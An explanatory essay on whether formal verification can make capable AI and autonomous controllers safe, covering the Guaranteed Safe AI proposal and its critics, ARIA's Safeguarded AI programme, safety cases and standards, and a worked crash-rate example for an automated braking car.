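*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to extend proofs from small controllers to very capable AI systems. The AI's outputs would reach the world only after passing through three components:

- a world model, which predicts what each output would lead to;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes;
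- a verifier, which checks the outputs against the specification, using the world model.

Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that nobody can build adequate models of the situations that matter most, or measure their starting conditions well enough. He argued that guarantees would therefore apply only to rough approximations of the world, over short periods. His example is NASA's Perseverance lander. Engineers verified its onboard software, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. He also asked how anyone could tell that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

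Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the range it predicts includes what really happens. The highway proof, for example, allowed for any braking or acceleration the car ahead was capable of, so it didn't need a model of the driver.

Ammann and Dickson disagree most sharply about biology. Dickson holds that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, by modelling how each one interacts with the proteins on the cell's surface. Because this check overestimates danger, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It is much easier than simulating a body, but it covers only one way for a DNA sequence to do harm, and somebody would have to show that the protein models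 never miss a dangerous pair. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one such biological proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson also describes the approach as a promise of zero failures. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may allow a stated probability of harm. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't guarantee complete safety, and recommends adding run-time monitors and a backup controller. A commenter on Ammann's post calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but when a guarantee depends on conditions, the monitor checks whether they hold. The braking car's monitor shows that this check may come too late.

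The reply is convincing for systems whose limits engineers can measure or derive from physics. Ammann considers the approach well suited to power grids and supply chains, and poorly suited to chatbots or to problems that depend on what individual people do. The approach clearly suits a car on an empty test track. In a city, the controller's developer can assume a maximum speed for every pedestrian, but if pedestrians in the model can step out anywhere at any time, the car may be provably safe only when it barely moves.

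The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2025) runs the main public programme in this area, Safeguarded AI. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team for the programme's second part, which was meant to support a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. It also widened the first part from assurance for the control of physical systems to a mathematical toolkit for areas including software and hardware verification.

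Since then, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page has described a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* lists control of physical systems as one possible application among several. Barwise expected models to fit software and chips best, so success there would be little evidence of whether Dickson is right about physical machines.

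### What cheaper proofs change

Ammann expects AI to make this work much faster, and cites a rise in scores from 26% to 63% within a year on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems. AI systems have become far better at proofs since then.

Making proofs easier to produce would help controller developers most where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. An AI program could propose an invariant or a barrier certificate, and a small, trusted proof checker could confirm it. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because the checker would reject a bad proposal. Developers could also repeat the proof for every software release and prove that the deployed code computes the same function as the verified network. Both often take too much effort at present.

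Producing proofs faster does not change the conditions a car will face, such as a wet road. If the car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, a proof that took a year gives no more assurance than one that took a minute. Quicker proofs may even make careless claims more common, because the easiest way to finish a proof is to assume more or guarantee less. A developer who counts completed proofs will be tempted to prove safety over a horizon of only two seconds.

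Reviewers will therefore spend less time checking proofs and more time reading assumptions. AI can help with this too, for example by generating surprising situations that the specification allows, so that a person notices what is missing. But Ammann doesn't want AI to write the world model unaided, since its mistakes would then become part of the guarantee.

### Safety cases and standards

Regulated industries often collect the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides one overall claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. For the braking car, separate claims would rest on the proof, measurements of the brakes, and checks of the installed program. Goal Structuring Notation is a standard way of drawing such an argument, with separate symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence, which makes unsupported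 assumptions easy to spot.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe several projects that work along these lines:

- One team studied a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no satellite navigation. The team identified hazards, including a fire or explosion, and derived safety requirements from them. It then tested whether the drone could retrace its path and land after losing its signal.
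- Another team used the notation for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes. The evidence included verification of the neural networks that interpret its sonar.
- A third team wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that catches space debris. Some appeared satisfied in simulation, but tests exposed the limits of the physical hardware.

Farrell and colleagues consider assuring autonomous systems an unsolved problem. A safety case can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought of, and the people who write it usually want the system deployed. An independent reviewer should look for missing parts of the argument as well as weak evidence.

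ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. The wet-road crash is one example, because the brakes, the sensor and the program all worked as designed. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, for instance by restricting where the car may drive. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't have to prove that none are left. Once the cars are on the road, developers have to keep watching for new hazards.

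In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the operating domain, show that their data cover it, and verify the trained model again after installing it on its final hardware. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, so it does not apply to a controller that flies an aircraft without human oversight.

### A small decision

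A company wants to deploy the braking car and will accept at most one crash with a stationary obstacle every two years. Its fleet makes 10,000 emergency stops a year, so the limit is 50 crashes per million stops. The rates in this example are invented.

The calculation rests on one inequality:

P(crash) ≤ P(crash while every assumption holds) + P(at least one assumption fails)

The last term is at most the sum of each assumption's chance of failing, whether or not the failures are independent. The result is an upper limit because a failed assumption doesn't always lead to a crash.

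| Per million emergency stops | 20 m/s, no proof | 20 m/s, with proof | 15 m/s, new proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash while every assumption holds | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Road grips less than assumed | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Sensor error larger than allowed | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Braking starts too late | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 630 | 131 | 36 |

The proof cuts the total by almost four-fifths, to 131 crashes per million stops. The 1 left in the top row allows for mistakes in the verifier or the installed program. The other 130 come from assumptions that fail, so a better proof of the same claim could prevent at most one crash per million stops. Halving the grip failures would prevent up to 50.

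At 131 per million, the company shouldn't deploy. It can instead limit the car to 15 m/s and prove a new claim that assumes braking of only 4 m/s². From that speed, the car can stop within the 40 m gap even on the wet road. Only ice and similar surfaces would still violate the grip assumption. The total falls to 36 per million, which leaves 14 per million for risks nobody has thought of.

Assumptions don't always dominate. If the controller had only a statistical certificate that allowed failures in 1% of scenarios, the top row could reach 10,000, and improving the sensor would make little difference.

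The 5 in the last column is the weakest number. By the 3/n rule, supporting it with tests alone would take 600,000 representative stops with no case of weaker grip. The company would have to rely instead on weather records and a rule that keeps the cars parked when there may be ice. An average also doesn't show how failures cluster. One unexpected frost could affect every car in the fleet on the same morning.

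The fleet would have to run for six years without a crash to show that the rate is below 50 per million. The braking monitors can reveal a mistake in the decision sooner, because they record weak grip even when the car stops in time. If the true rate were 5 per million, the chance of two or more such records in the first year would be about one in 800, so two confirmed cases would be a good reason to take the cars off the road and recalculate.
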